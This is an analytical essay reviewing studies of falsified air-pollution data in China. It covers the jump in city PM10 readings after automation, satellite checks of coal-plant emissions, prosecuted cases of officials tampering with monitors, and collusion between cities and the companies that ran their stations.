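Other changes in the data give some idea of how the understatement worked. The standard deviation of daily readings within a month rose by about 42 percent after automation. Greenstone and colleagues expected the spread to increase because made-up figures vary less than real ones. But the average also rose by almost the same proportion. If bureaus had been subtracting a fixed amount from every reading, the switch would have raised the average and left the spread unchanged. If they had been reporting about 70 percent of each true value, both would have risen by about 43 percent. On average, the pattern looks more like scaling down than subtraction, though individual cities may have done quite different things.

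The correlation between PM10 and the satellite data supports this reading. Adjusted for weather, it rose from 0.22 before automation to 0.41 afterwards. When the researchers also removed each station's average and national changes over time, it was 0.12 both before and after automation. The new figures were therefore much better at showing which places were dirty, but apparently no better at showing when a given place was dirtier than usual. A bureau that always reported 70 percent of the true level would produce this pattern, because its city would look too clean next to others but its months would still rank correctly from cleanest to dirtiest. Greenstone and colleagues warn that optical depth varies little over time in any one place, so the evidence on changes over time is weak. It fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues, however, that the API contained useful information despite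 the false blue-sky days.

The clustering around thresholds seen in the 2000s was absent from the new data. The researchers tested for a jump in frequency at seven boundaries of the new Air Quality Index, including the old blue-sky limit of 150 micrograms, and found none that was close to statistically significant. This is good news, but officials also had less reason to aim for that limit. The new index added PM2.5, ozone and carbon monoxide, so a PM10 average of 149 did much less to ensure that a day counted as good.

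The stations also measured nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide. These had seldom determined a city's API, so officials had little reason to understate them. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 parts per billion. The working paper gives this as a 6 percent increase, but the yearly averages in its appendix are about 20 parts per billion, which would make it about 15 percent. The estimated rise in sulphur dioxide, 1.6 parts per billion, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The contrast with PM10 suggests that understatement was greatest where officials had the most to gain from it. The evidence from sulphur dioxide is weaker, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of a third.

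### What the jump leaves open

The study measures the combined effect of several changes. Real-time transmission, alerts, stricter minimums and hourly publication arrived together, along with a new index and considerable political attention. No group of cities received the real-time link without the alerts, or the alerts without the publicity, so there is no way to tell how much each part contributed. The switch may also have given bureaus a convenient time to start reporting accurately, because they could blame a sudden rise in reported pollution on the new system. Another government that copied only the real-time link could not count on the same correction.

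Nor does a jump prove that the later figures were true. If U is the amount by which a city understates its pollution, and the air itself does not change on the day of the switch, then:

jump = U before − U after

A jump of 35 micrograms could equally mean that a city used to understate its pollution by 35 and now reports it accurately, or that it used to understate it by 50 and now understates it by 15. The jump is therefore a minimum estimate of the earlier understatement, as long as cities did not start overstating their pollution.

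Some evidence suggests that the remaining understatement was not enormous. Between 2013 and 2016, reported PM10 fell by 22 percent and satellite optical depth by 18 percent, so the official improvement roughly matched an outside measure. But this comparison would not detect a constant understatement. The automatic alerts could also miss it if neighbouring stations understated by similar amounts.

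Officials still had the opportunity to tamper with the data because local governments ran the stations until the outsourcing reform that Fisman and colleagues study. In December 2016, China made tampering with monitors a crime after a string of scandals, according to Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016).

### Which cities had understated most

The size of the jump varied widely between cities. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate it separately for 74 of them, but not for the other 49, which had published no PM10 figures for more than two months before the switch while installing and testing the new instruments.

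Reported PM10 rose in more than 70 percent of the 74 cities. The rise was statistically significant in 33 of them, compared with about two expected by chance. The average rise was 28.2 micrograms in the published version, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). A few extreme cases raised this average a lot. In the working paper, 12 cities had jumps of more than 75 micrograms, and giving more weight to cities with precise estimates cut the average to 17. The 41 cities without a significant rise were not necessarily honest, because many of the individual estimates are too imprecise to detect a moderate jump.

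Poorer cities understated pollution more. Cities one standard deviation higher in log income per head were 12 percentage points less likely to show a significant jump, and their jumps were about 12 micrograms smaller. Richer cities may have had residents who demanded accurate figures and governments more willing to provide them.

Dirtier cities also understated their pollution more. Since the old figures were unreliable, the researchers trained a neural network on post-automation data to estimate each city's true pollution before automation. The network predicted PM10 from satellite readings, weather, location and month, and it explained 81 percent of the variation in data not used to train it. For the earlier period, its estimates averaged 24 micrograms, or 29 percent, above what the cities had reported. A city whose estimated pollution was one standard deviation higher was 18 percentage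 points more likely to show a significant jump, and its jump was about 21 micrograms larger.

Guojun He, one of the researchers, discussed the likely reason in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). Governments in dirty areas found their targets harder to meet, so they had more to gain from false figures. That is plausible, but part of the correlation probably comes from the method. If two cities both report 70 percent of their true pollution, the dirtier one hides more micrograms. The network also learned each city's level from the readings after the switch, and those readings determine the size of the jump. Unusually high readings in that period would therefore raise both the city's estimated level and its jump.

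The share of a city's civil servants convicted in the national anti-corruption campaign had no significant relation to understatement before adjustment for income and pollution, and only an inconsistent one afterwards. Among the 74 cities, those whose Communist Party secretary had a science or engineering degree were about 21 percentage points less likely to show a significant jump. This difference almost vanished when the researchers added 44 of the cities with gaps in their data, using a cruder comparison of the first halves of 2013 and 2014 where necessary.

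### What residents did with the new figures

False figures had also misled residents about the air they breathed. Greenstone and colleagues had no detailed sales data from before automation, so they counted searches for anti-haze face masks and air filters on Baidu, China's largest search engine. In later data, such searches closely followed online sales. Garnache and colleagues give the published estimates as an increase of 200 percent in searches for masks and 28 percent in searches for filters. Mask searches started from a very low level, which makes the percentage increase look more dramatic than it was. Still, searches for both products were higher 7 to 12 months after the switch than before it.

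The working paper's breakdown suggests that residents discovering their city had lied to them explains at most part of the rise in searches. In cities with signs of understatement, mask searches rose by roughly 320 percent and filter searches by 26 percent. But they also rose in cities where the researchers had found no understatement, by about 160 and 13 percent. Residents there were responding to something other than a corrected PM10 figure, such as the new hourly readings, the first official figures for PM2.5 or the news coverage that came with them. Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge that even the extra increase in cities with signs of understatement might reflect heavier news coverage.

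The same difficulty affects the estimate by Barwick and colleagues that the programme's health benefits were about ten times its costs. The estimate covers the whole programme, which gave residents both more information and more accurate information. Even a city that had always reported honestly could benefit, because its residents could now check the air hour by hour and stay indoors when it was bad. It is unknown how much of the benefit came from ending the false reports, although hourly publication would have been worth far less in a city like Shijiazhuang if the bureau had still been falsifying the numbers.

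## Coal plants whose monitors disagreed with satellites

Like the automated city stations, coal plants' chimney monitors send their readings straight to the government, but each plant owns its instruments and can influence a reading before the government receives it. Plants also have a financial reason to do so. *Substantial emission reductions from Chinese power plants* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical 300-megawatt unit spends 11.7 yuan per megawatt-hour on controlling sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that helps form fine particles. Switching off the control equipment would save that unit about 3,500 yuan an hour at full output.

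China's central government automatically monitors more than 30,000 polluting plants, and local governments monitor over 200,000 more, according to BFI China, a research centre of the University of Chicago.

The plants' hourly readings became public only when automatic reporting began, so, unlike for the cities, researchers had no earlier figures to compare them with. Karplus and colleagues instead used satellite measurements, which the plants could not alter. They checked whether satellites detected the reductions in sulphur dioxide that the plants reported when the government tightened its limits.

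### The limits of July 2014

Existing coal plants had to meet the new limits by 1 July 2014. In most of the country, the maximum allowed concentration in chimney gas fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. It fell to 50 in "key regions", populous and heavily polluted areas mainly around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

The study covers 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai from November 2013 to July 2016. The 143 plants outside the key regions averaged 170 milligrams before the deadline, so the average plant there already met its new limit. The 113 plants in key regions averaged 89, well within the old limit but far above the new one, so they had much more reason to fake a reduction.

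To estimate the effect of the deadline, the researchers used this equation for both the chimney and the satellite data:

E = αP + γ + θ + βX + ε

E is the natural logarithm of sulphur dioxide at a plant, or in the air around it, in a given month. P is 0 before July 2014 and 1 from then on. γ is the plant's usual level in that calendar year, θ is the usual level for that month of the year, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. X covers the weather and the number of missing satellite readings, and is used only for the satellite data.

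The coefficient α is the change at the deadline. Each plant gets a new baseline every January, so α depends on how much sulphur dioxide fell between the first and second halves of 2014, beyond the normal seasonal change. Reductions in 2015 or later do not count towards it.

### How a satellite can check a chimney

An instrument on NASA's Aura satellite measures the total sulphur dioxide in the column of air below it. Valerie Karplus and colleagues averaged its readings within 35 kilometres of each plant. Sulphur dioxide suits this purpose because it does not last long in the air. It also comes from large industrial sources rather than vehicles, as Karplus explains in *Tracking emissions in China*, an interview published with Stauffer.

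The satellite cannot distinguish one chimney from another nearby, so the researchers compared the two measures only for relatively isolated plants, meaning those that accounted for at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres. Only 35 plants, about one in seven, met this threshold.

Even around these plants, the satellite measure should fall by less than the chimney readings, because it also includes pollution from other sources. If a plant produces two thirds of the local sulphur dioxide and cuts its emissions by 30 percent, the total falls by 20 percent.

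The comparison also tests changes rather than levels. Suppose a plant reports a fraction k of its true concentration T. Its reported concentration is then R = kT, and the change in its logarithm is:

Δ ln R = Δ ln T + Δ ln k

If a plant always reports 70 percent of its true emissions, k does not change and the last term is zero. Its reported percentage reduction will match its real one, and the plant will pass the test. A mismatch appears only if a plant starts understating its emissions by more than before.

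### Where the readings agreed and where they didn't

The study's results are in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms. A coefficient α corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (e^α − 1). For small changes this is close to 100 × α, but a fall of 0.509 log points is a fall of 40 percent, not 51.

| Plants | Chimney readings, log points | Chimney readings, percent | Satellite, log points | Satellite, percent |
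|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 plants | −0.139 | −13% | not compared | not compared |
| All isolated plants | −0.368 | −31% | −0.183 | −17% |
| Isolated, outside key regions | −0.325 | −28% | −0.208 | −19% |
| Isolated, in key regions | −0.509 | −40% | +0.004 | 0% |
| Large isolated, outside key regions | −0.293 | −25% | −0.227 | −20% |
| Large isolated, in key regions | −0.536 | −41% | +0.016 | +2% |

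Outside the key regions, the two measures agree about as well as one could expect. The satellite decline is roughly two thirds of the reported one, which would make sense if the plants produced about two thirds of the sulphur dioxide around them. Among plants with at least 70 percent of the local power capacity, the two declines were almost identical, at 0.268 and 0.270 log points.

In the key regions, plants reported a larger reduction, but the satellite measure did not change. If the plants there also produced two thirds of the local sulphur dioxide, a real cut of 40 percent should have lowered the satellite measure by about 27 percent. The 95 percent margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 17 percent. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that these plants went from reporting all of their emissions to reporting about 60 percent of them.

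Karplus and colleagues call manipulation in the key regions "plausible", which fits the evidence. They suggest that managers falsified readings or selectively left some out. Stauffer adds that plants may have fitted monitors to only a few chimneys, or switched them off when emissions were high.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

If nearby factories had increased their emissions just as the plants cut theirs, the two changes could have cancelled out in the satellite data. Readings from other monitored industrial firms within 35 kilometres showed no significant change at the deadline. In the key regions, the estimated change was slightly negative, whereas this explanation requires an increase. But the readings came from the same kind of firm-owned monitors, so the check is not fully independent. It also leaves out unmonitored workshops and household stoves.

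Steady pollution from other sources could also hide a real cut from the satellite. The isolated plants had about the same share of local power capacity in both kinds of region, 81 percent in key regions and 82 percent elsewhere, but their shares of local sulphur dioxide may have differed. Key-region plants were already cleaner before the deadline, and steelworks or other industry may have produced more of the pollution around them. If the key-region plants produced less than about 44 percent of the local sulphur dioxide, a real 40 percent cut in their emissions would fall within the satellite's margin of error. The study doesn't report those shares, so this objection is the hardest to dismiss.

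A plant could have generated more of its power in older boilers without monitors. Its chimney readings would then all be true, but its total emissions might not fall. Karplus and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this explanation and falsification equally well. The difference matters when deciding whether to prosecute a plant, but in both cases the automatic readings showed an improvement that did not occur in the air.

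Higher electricity output is very unlikely to explain the disagreement, although some plants may have run more. The chimney instruments record the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas, while the satellite measures the amount in the air, so a plant that cut its concentration but burned more coal could emit as much as before. To cancel a 40 percent cut in concentration, however, plants across the group would have had to raise their output by about two-thirds within a few months.

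The satellite data are noisy because they come in grid cells roughly 25 kilometres across and cloud interrupts them. Random errors would make the estimate less precise, but they would not bias it towards zero. The satellite did detect a decline around plants outside the key regions, and leaving out the adjustment for missing readings did not change the overall result.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a false deadline, as if the limits had changed in July 2015. The results are less reassuring than they suggest. Plants' reported emissions rose slightly, but the satellite data gave an estimated fall of 0.129 log points, or 12 percent. The researchers describe the satellite estimates as very small, yet this one is about two thirds the size of the decline found at the real deadline. It is statistically insignificant only because its margin of error is very wide.

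The key-region results rest on only 190 monthly observations, equivalent to full records from about six plants over the study's 33 months. Standard errors calculated from so few plants tend to be too small. The satellite decline was 0.21 log points smaller in the key regions than elsewhere. If the two estimates are independent, the published standard errors imply a t-statistic of about 1.7 for this difference, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. The mismatch is suggestive, but a few unusual plants could have produced it.

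The raw averages also give less reason for suspicion than the regression does. Satellite readings of sulphur dioxide around the study's key-region plants were 19 percent lower after the deadline than before it, compared with 16 percent lower elsewhere. These averages are a poor test of the policy, because the period before the deadline includes a whole winter and the later period covers two years. They do show that the air around the key-region plants became cleaner over the full period. The mismatch is at the deadline, when plants reported a sudden improvement that the satellite data did not confirm.

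### What happened after gaps in the data

Karplus and colleagues also examined periods of missing monitor data, 19 days long on average, during which firms reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. They compared the 15 days before each period with the 15 days after it.

Outside the key regions, the readings were similar before and after. In the key regions after July 2014, plants met the limit much more often once their readings resumed.

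This would make sense if plants had used the gaps to adjust their instruments, or if they had repaired or upgraded their pollution controls, which key-region plants had more need to do because of the stricter limit. The length of the gaps doesn't show which explanation is right. Tang and colleagues report that Chinese power plants must shut down every year for 9 to 30 days of maintenance, so 19 days is an ordinary length for legitimate work.

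The significance of a gap depends on whether the plant was generating electricity at the time. A boiler that is shut down emits nothing, but one that keeps running with broken controls may pollute more than at any other time, and none of that pollution is recorded. Comparing the dates of the gaps with hourly electricity output would help distinguish the two cases. Karplus and colleagues recommend requiring monitors to record emissions from every boiler whenever the plant is operating.

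### Plants that openly reported breaking the limit

Many plants in key regions did not hide their violations. Before July 2014, nearly all hourly readings in those regions met the old limit. Afterwards, only about half met the new one, and as of June 2016 nearly half of the plants there had still not complied. Outside the key regions, compliance dipped below 90 percent for a few months and was close to 100 percent by early 2015.

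Plants reported their own violations to the government month after month, which hardly any would have done if they could all have falsified their readings easily and safely. Some managers must have been unable or unwilling to falsify data, even though the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. In key regions, compliance was worst at small combined heat and power plants that answered to county governments. Their older boilers were probably expensive to improve, so the high rate of reported violations is believable.

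However, a plant could report breaking the limit and still understate its emissions. If it emitted 120 milligrams and reported 70, for example, it would have reported a violation but understated its emissions by 42 percent. Karplus made a similar point to Stauffer, suggesting that firms in key regions might be both manipulating their data and complying less. She also thought some managers might have given up when faced with such a large cut on such short notice.

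### Large reductions across the country

There is good evidence that Chinese coal plants have become much cleaner, whatever happened in the key regions in 2014. In September 2014 the government announced "ultra-low" limits, including one of 35 milligrams for sulphur dioxide. Using readings from instruments covering 96 to 98 percent of the country's thermal power capacity, Tang and colleagues estimated that power plants' annual emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by 65 percent between 2014 and 2017, nitrogen oxides by 60 percent and particles by 72 percent.

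Plants had the equipment and a financial reason to make real reductions. By the end of 2017, they had upgraded 591 million kilowatts of existing coal capacity. The government paid existing units that met the limits a subsidy of 10 yuan per megawatt-hour, while meeting them added about 7 yuan per megawatt-hour to a typical unit's operating costs. Complying could therefore be profitable, but a plant that collected the subsidy without running its equipment would have made more.

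Satellite data also support a large national decline in sulphur dioxide emissions. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* (2017) compares satellite estimates of the gas with coal consumption in the two countries. In 2005–2007, both emitted roughly 12 to 16 grams per kilogram of coal. By 2015, China's figure had dropped to 2 or 3 grams, while India's had barely changed. The drop suggests that China's pollution controls were removing about 80 percent of the gas it would otherwise have emitted. A fault in the satellite instrument would probably have affected both countries' figures, so it is unlikely to explain China's decline.

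This evidence covers all coal use, and mostly from before the ultra-low limits, so it cannot confirm the 65 percent figure for 2014 to 2017. But it shows that large reductions reported by Chinese industry can be real.

Even widespread underreporting would not erase the reduction in Tang and colleagues' figures. Suppose that every plant reported all of its emissions in 2014 but only 60 percent of them in 2017, as the key-region mismatch would imply if falsification explained all of it. Reported emissions in 2017 were 35 percent of the 2014 level, so true emissions would have been about 58 percent of that level, a decline of about 42 percent.

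### How the national estimates treated doubtful data

The reliability of the national estimates depends partly on what the researchers did with missing readings. In a later description of the same dataset, Tang and colleagues set out their rules, which follow official guidelines:

| Length of gap | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | Fill it with the average of the nearest valid readings before and after |
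| More than 24 hours but less than 5 days | Fill it with the plant's average for that month |
| 5 days or more | Treat it as a maintenance shutdown and leave it out |

They also discarded values outside the instruments' measuring range and filled those gaps in the same way. Missing and out-of-range values together made up only about 1.1 percent of operating hours.

That low figure excludes the long gaps that Karplus and colleagues found suspicious. A 19-day gap would count as a shutdown and be left out of the plant's average concentration. The researchers then multiplied that average by an estimate of all the coal the plant burned that month, so they would assume that any coal burned during the gap was as clean as the rest.

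A plant might run for 30 days but record emissions on only 11 of them, at 30 milligrams. If its controls are broken for the other 19 days and the gas contains 400 milligrams, the true average is 264, but the method would give 30.

Most of the long gaps in 2015 were probably real shutdowns, since they made up about 17 percent of the time, close to the official figure of 19 percent for the time that thermal plants were shut down. But a few plants could easily have kept running during the gaps without noticeably changing an average across thousands of units.

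The researchers also simulated the effect of measurement errors. The rules allow a qualified instrument an error of 5 percent for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides and 15 percent for particles. Random errors within these limits changed the estimated total by less than 1 percent, because errors at different plants and hours largely cancelled out. Falsification would not cancel out, because plants have reason only to lower their readings. If every plant understated its emissions by 20 percent, the national total would be 20 percent too low, however many plants the dataset included.

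Zhang, Bo and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of current and future policies on emissions*, also used chimney readings after screening them. They estimated that coal plants emitted 1.32 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2015, 75 percent less than they got with an older method that did not use the readings. They attribute the difference to recent improvements in pollution control that older estimates may not fully reflect. Those improvements probably explain much of the gap, but understated readings would also widen it, so the comparison does not show whether the instruments were accurate.

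Tang and colleagues write that the chimney data still need serious verification, for example by measuring concentrations from the air. This acknowledgement is more notable because the environment ministry gave them exclusive access to the national data and some of them worked at its institutes. Current figures need the same verification, including a ministry official's September 2026 report that 96 percent of coal power capacity met the ultra-low limits, as described in Sxcoal's *China says 96% of coal power capacity meets ultra-low emission standards* (2026).

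### Why clustering would mean less at a chimney

None of these studies tests whether plants' readings cluster just below the limit for chimney emissions; the evidence of clustering comes from cities. The statistical evidence against coal plants is that their readings disagree with an independent measure.

A discontinuity test would be easy to run on the plants' data. One instrument produces up to 8,760 hourly readings a year, compared with a city's 365 daily reports, so even a small jump at the 50-milligram limit might be detectable. Interpreting the jump would be harder, because a plant, unlike a city, can adjust its pollution controls while watching its own readings. Removing more sulphur dioxide costs money, so the plant has good reason to aim just below the limit, and accurate readings could cluster there too.

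Plants can also change their emissions quickly when they have a reason to. Karplus and Wu (2020) found in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* that sulphur dioxide concentrations at coal plants fell by 25 to 27 percent during month-long central inspections and rose again afterwards. A pile-up of readings at 48 or 49 milligrams could therefore come from careful operation as well as falsification. An honest operator would still find it hard to avoid 51 entirely, so an extremely sharp break would be suspicious, but a moderate one would be much weaker evidence of falsification than it is in a city's data.

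## Falsification that continued after automation

Direct transmission protects a reading only after the instrument has produced it. Before then, someone who wants lower figures can change the air around the station, interfere with the instrument, or persuade the people who maintain it to help. Chinese authorities have caught local officials spraying water at monitors and blocking samplers with cotton. The evidence that cities also persuaded the companies that maintain their stations to help comes from statistics rather than court cases.

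### Water and cotton

Spraying water is the simplest method because it requires no key or password. The water makes particles settle, so the analyser correctly measures air that is cleaner than the rest of the city's. Officials in Xinyu and Xinyang, two metal-producing cities, lowered their readings this way, according to The Daily Star's *China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring*. China's national rules on falsified monitoring data count spraying as tampering, along with blocking an inlet and moving a station without approval.

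In Xi'an, a large city in the northwest, officials targeted the monitoring instruments. The ministry had hired a company from Wuhan to maintain the station in the city's Chang'an district, so district officials were not supposed to go inside. But when the station moved to a university rooftop on 4 February 2016, Li Sen, the head of the district's monitoring unit, got hold of a key and memorised the password to the monitors, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

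According to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018), Li stuffed cotton into the samplers 12 times over the next month, and three of his subordinates did so another 12 times. Li told the court that the district's environment chief had ordered him to do whatever it took to lower the readings. Li had also sent his boss a photo of a sampler and explained how to tamper with it.

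The court compared the station's PM10 readings, in micrograms, with those of stations nearby:

| Time | Chang'an station | Nearby stations, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 361 to 213 | 316 to 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | 188 to 426 | 318 to 310 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | 426 to 309 | 310 to 304 |

On the first evening, the station's reading roughly halved relative to those of nearby stations. The next afternoon it more than doubled within an hour, presumably because someone had removed the cotton.

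The national centre noticed the low readings during an audit on 5 March, about a month after the tampering began. By then the ministry had published the false figures online, and it later used them in a ranking of 74 cities that it sent to the State Council. Real-time data also helped the officials cheat. Fisman and colleagues cite press reports that the officials could follow their district's readings and ranking on an app, and sometimes removed the cotton when the figures became implausibly low.

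In Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, an official carried two samplers out of view of the security cameras and put cotton balls inside them. Two days later the station reported about 15 micrograms of PM2.5, while other stations in the district reported more than four times as much. The courts sentenced seven people from the two districts to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

The tampering in Linfen, a heavily polluted city in Shanxi province, was on a larger scale and began after private companies had taken over the country's stations. In January 2017 the ministry summoned the city's government over its pollution. Two months later the head of the city's environmental bureau asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The people who did this were to get 3,000 yuan a month, and masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities, according to China Daily's *City told to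 correct problems of false air data*. Over the following year they tampered with six stations more than 100 times. Five people, including the bureau chief, received prison sentences of six months to two years, and 11 others went to a detention house for four to six months.

According to China Daily, the national centre reported Linfen's abnormal data to the ministry in March 2018, so detection took nearly a year rather than a month. Tampering with six stations may have made each one stand out less from its neighbours.

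### Comparison with American monitors

Court cases can't show how common tampering was, because they cover only the people who got caught. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021, *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*) looked for tampering in hourly PM2.5 data from 2015 to 2017 by comparing government stations in five cities with the monitors at American diplomatic posts. This comparison had become possible because the official network now measured PM2.5 too.

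Two monitors a few kilometres apart never agree exactly, so the researchers looked for hours in which the usual relationship between them broke down. In simplified notation, their equation is:

E = α + βG + γI + ε

E is the American reading in a given hour and G is the Chinese one. I is 1 in the hour under test and 0 in all others, so γ measures how far that hour departs from the usual relationship between the two readings. A positive γ means the Chinese reading was too low, given the American one. The researchers searched the whole record this way and kept the hours in which γ was significant at the 1 percent level. By chance alone, about one hour in 100 would meet that threshold, and the Chinese reading would be too low in about half of those.

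| City | Unusual hours expected by chance | Unusual hours found | Share with the Chinese reading too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 208 | 310 | 64% |
| Shenyang | 201 | 293 | 79% |
| Shanghai | 196 | 189 | 49% |
| Guangzhou | 203 | 273 | 68% |
| Chengdu | 204 | 325 | 73% |

Four of the five cities had too many unusual hours, and the Chinese reading was usually lower. Shanghai showed no sign of manipulation in this comparison, and Ghanem and Zhang didn't list it as suspect for the 2000s either.

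Turiel and Kaufmann checked their method in two ways. They first applied it to five pairs of neighbouring stations in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect false data, and found no significant excess of unusual hours in any pair. They then applied it to Xinyu and Xinyang, where the ministry had said that officials falsified the readings of one station in each city in September and October 2017. Out of 18 two-month periods, September and October 2017 had the strongest signs of manipulation in both cities. Several earlier periods also looked suspicious, but none did after the officials were caught. These results are good evidence that the method detects real tampering.

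Their argument from timing is weaker. Positive values of γ were more common when the American monitor recorded heavy pollution, which the researchers interpret as officials hiding the worst hours. But γ is positive precisely when the American reading is unusually high, so the method produces some correlation on its own. Shanghai had the same correlation without any excess of unusual hours.

This method detects only a small amount of understatement. Across the five cities, the Chinese reading was too low in about 940 hours, compared with about 510 expected by chance. The surplus of roughly 430 hours is 0.4 percent of the record. In the most polluted of the unusual hours, the average shortfall ranged from 63 to 304 micrograms depending on the city. Even if officials had hidden 304 micrograms in every surplus hour, the overall average would have fallen by only about 1.3 micrograms.

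These results are compatible with a large gain from automation. Hourly reporting and the end of the blue-sky target removed the old reasons and methods for manipulation, but officials still had to show that pollution was falling every year. The American monitors also recorded a fall in PM2.5 of more than 25 percent between 2013 and 2017, so a large part of the reported improvement was real. False readings on the worst days can still do harm, because that is when residents most need accurate warnings.

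Like the satellite comparison at coal plants, the method cannot detect steady understatement, because it would become part of the usual relationship between the two monitors.

### Six companies and twelve lots

The ministry's October 2015 tender took the stations away from the cities and divided the country into twelve lots. Six companies won two lots each and operated them from 2016 to 2018. Fisman and colleagues studied what the cities did afterward.

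The ministry tried to prevent collusion between the companies and local governments. It paid the full cost of running the stations, so that no company depended on a city for its fee. Each company monitored cities in several provinces, which made close ties with any one government less likely. Most provinces had two operators, probably so that the ministry could compare neighbouring cities that different companies monitored. The tender rules also seem to have barred companies from cities where they or their subsidiaries were based.

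But the six companies were major suppliers of monitoring equipment, and cities were their customers. Local environmental bureaus bought equipment and services for their own additional stations, mostly in industrial zones and less urban areas. Nothing prevented a city from giving this business to the company that ran its national stations.

The researchers collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus awarded to the six companies between 2015 and 2018. For each pair of city and company, they recorded whether the city signed a contract with that company in each quarter:

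contract = β × (own operator × after 2015) + controls + ε

"Own operator" is 1 if the company runs the city's national stations and 0 if it is one of the other five. The controls account for how likely each city and company usually are to sign a contract, and for changes over time that affect all of a city's purchases or all of a company's sales. β is therefore the extra increase in a city's contracts with its own operator after the reform began.

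The likelihood of a contract in a given quarter more than doubled after the reform, rising by an estimated 16.6 percentage points from 12.5 percent. It rose abruptly at the start of 2016, with no sign of an earlier trend, and stayed high.

These figures cover only the 128 pairs that signed at least one contract during the four years. Across all pairs of cities and companies, the increase is 1.2 percentage points on a base of 0.9 percent. The proportional increase is the same, which suggests that the choice of sample did not create the result. Contracts of this kind were rare, however. Only 34 of the 291 cities in the study's comparison bought anything from their own operator between 2016 and 2018, and those 34 were more populous and more polluted than the others.

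### What happened to the readings

The researchers then looked at whether reported pollution changed after a city signed its first contract with its operator. They used daily data from nearly 1,500 stations and estimated:

ln P = βC + weather + station + day + other controls + ε

P is the pollution a station reported, and C switches from 0 to 1 when the city signs the contract. The other controls allow for gradual trends in each city and for quarterly changes in each province and at each operator. The researchers ran the same equation on a NASA estimate of PM2.5 that combines satellite data with atmospheric models. The table gives their results converted to percentages.

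| Measure | Change after the contract | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 reported by stations | −5.4% | −8.7% to −2.0% |
| PM10 reported by stations | −4.1% | −7.3% to −0.9% |
| Air Quality Index | −3.2% | −5.9% to −0.6% |
| PM2.5 from satellite data | +0.1% | −3.0% to +3.3% |

Reported PM2.5 fell soon after the contract and stayed lower, while the satellite estimate did not change. The gap between the two widened by a statistically significant amount, about as much as reported PM2.5 fell.

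The satellite estimate is a rough benchmark because its original grid cells are more than 50 kilometres across, so it could miss an improvement confined to the streets around a station. The researchers also checked raw satellite measurements of aerosol optical depth within 5 and 10 kilometres of the stations, and these did not fall either.

The drop in reported PM2.5 after a contract was more than a third smaller in unusually wet periods. Fisman and colleagues suggest that someone was spraying water near the stations, which would make less difference when it was already raining. If so, an operator would only have had to ignore a truck with a water cannon, without falsifying anything itself. This is an inference from a pattern in the data, and they name no company that did it.

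This understatement was much smaller than the one automation had revealed. Reported PM10 in the contracting cities averaged about 95 micrograms, so a 4 percent drop is about 4 micrograms, whereas reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms when the stations first reported automatically.

The contracts also cannot explain much of the national trend. The researchers observed that the worst readings of each month kept falling at the stations after 2016, while the equivalent satellite readings stayed flat. But contracting cities supplied only about 13 percent of the station data. A 5 percent drop in their readings would lower the national average by about 0.7 percent, so any larger gap between stations and satellites needs another explanation.

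### Promotion prospects

If officials were manipulating the readings, we would expect those who could still be promoted to do it more often. City party secretaries normally retire at 60 and must be able to serve at least three more years to be promoted, so those who were 58 or older at the National People's Congress in March 2018 had little chance of promotion.

Outside the four cities that the central government administers directly, the reform raised contracts with a city's own operator by an estimated 3.5 percentage points where the secretary was 58 or older, but this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was about 22 points larger where the secretary was 57 or younger. The effect was strongest among secretaries nearing the age cut-off and dropped sharply between 57 and 58, which is consistent with promotion being the motive.

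This evidence is more fragile than it looks, because the result depends on leaving out the four cities. There is a good reason to leave them out, since their party secretaries can stay until 65. But when they are included, the increase for older secretaries is 11 points and statistically significant. Only four city-company pairs account for this change, which suggests that the result is based on few contracts.

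### Less enforcement near the stations

A city that can artificially lower its pollution readings has less reason to punish the factories that affect them. The researchers examined 9,543 air pollution penalties that local bureaus imposed from 2016 to 2018. They compared polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a national monitoring station with firms 30 to 45 kilometres from it, too far away to affect its readings much.

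After a city signed a contract with its operator, the likelihood of a penalty in a given quarter fell by 2.7 percentage points for nearby firms relative to distant ones. The average likelihood before the contract was 2.9 percent. Only part of the relative decline came from fewer penalties near the stations. A version of the analysis that separates the two groups puts the relative decline at 2.2 points and finds that the likelihood for distant firms rose by 1.3 points. The likelihood for nearby firms therefore fell by about 0.9 points, or roughly a third.

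The firms near the stations had about twice the assets of the distant ones, and nearby plants emitted about one and a half times as much nitrogen oxide. Cities seem to have shifted their attention from large polluters to smaller ones that mattered less to the local economy. Penalties for water, noise and soil pollution did not change in this way, so cities probably did not relax enforcement in general.

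### How much of the reform's benefit was lost

Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed such contracts. They compared satellite estimates of PM2.5 in the last quarters of 2015 and 2018. Among the more polluted half of cities, those that had bought from their operator ended up 0.56 micrograms worse off than the others. An earlier study by Axbard and Deng had estimated that real-time monitoring reduced PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. The 0.56 difference is about 65 percent of the higher figure and 130 percent of the lower one.

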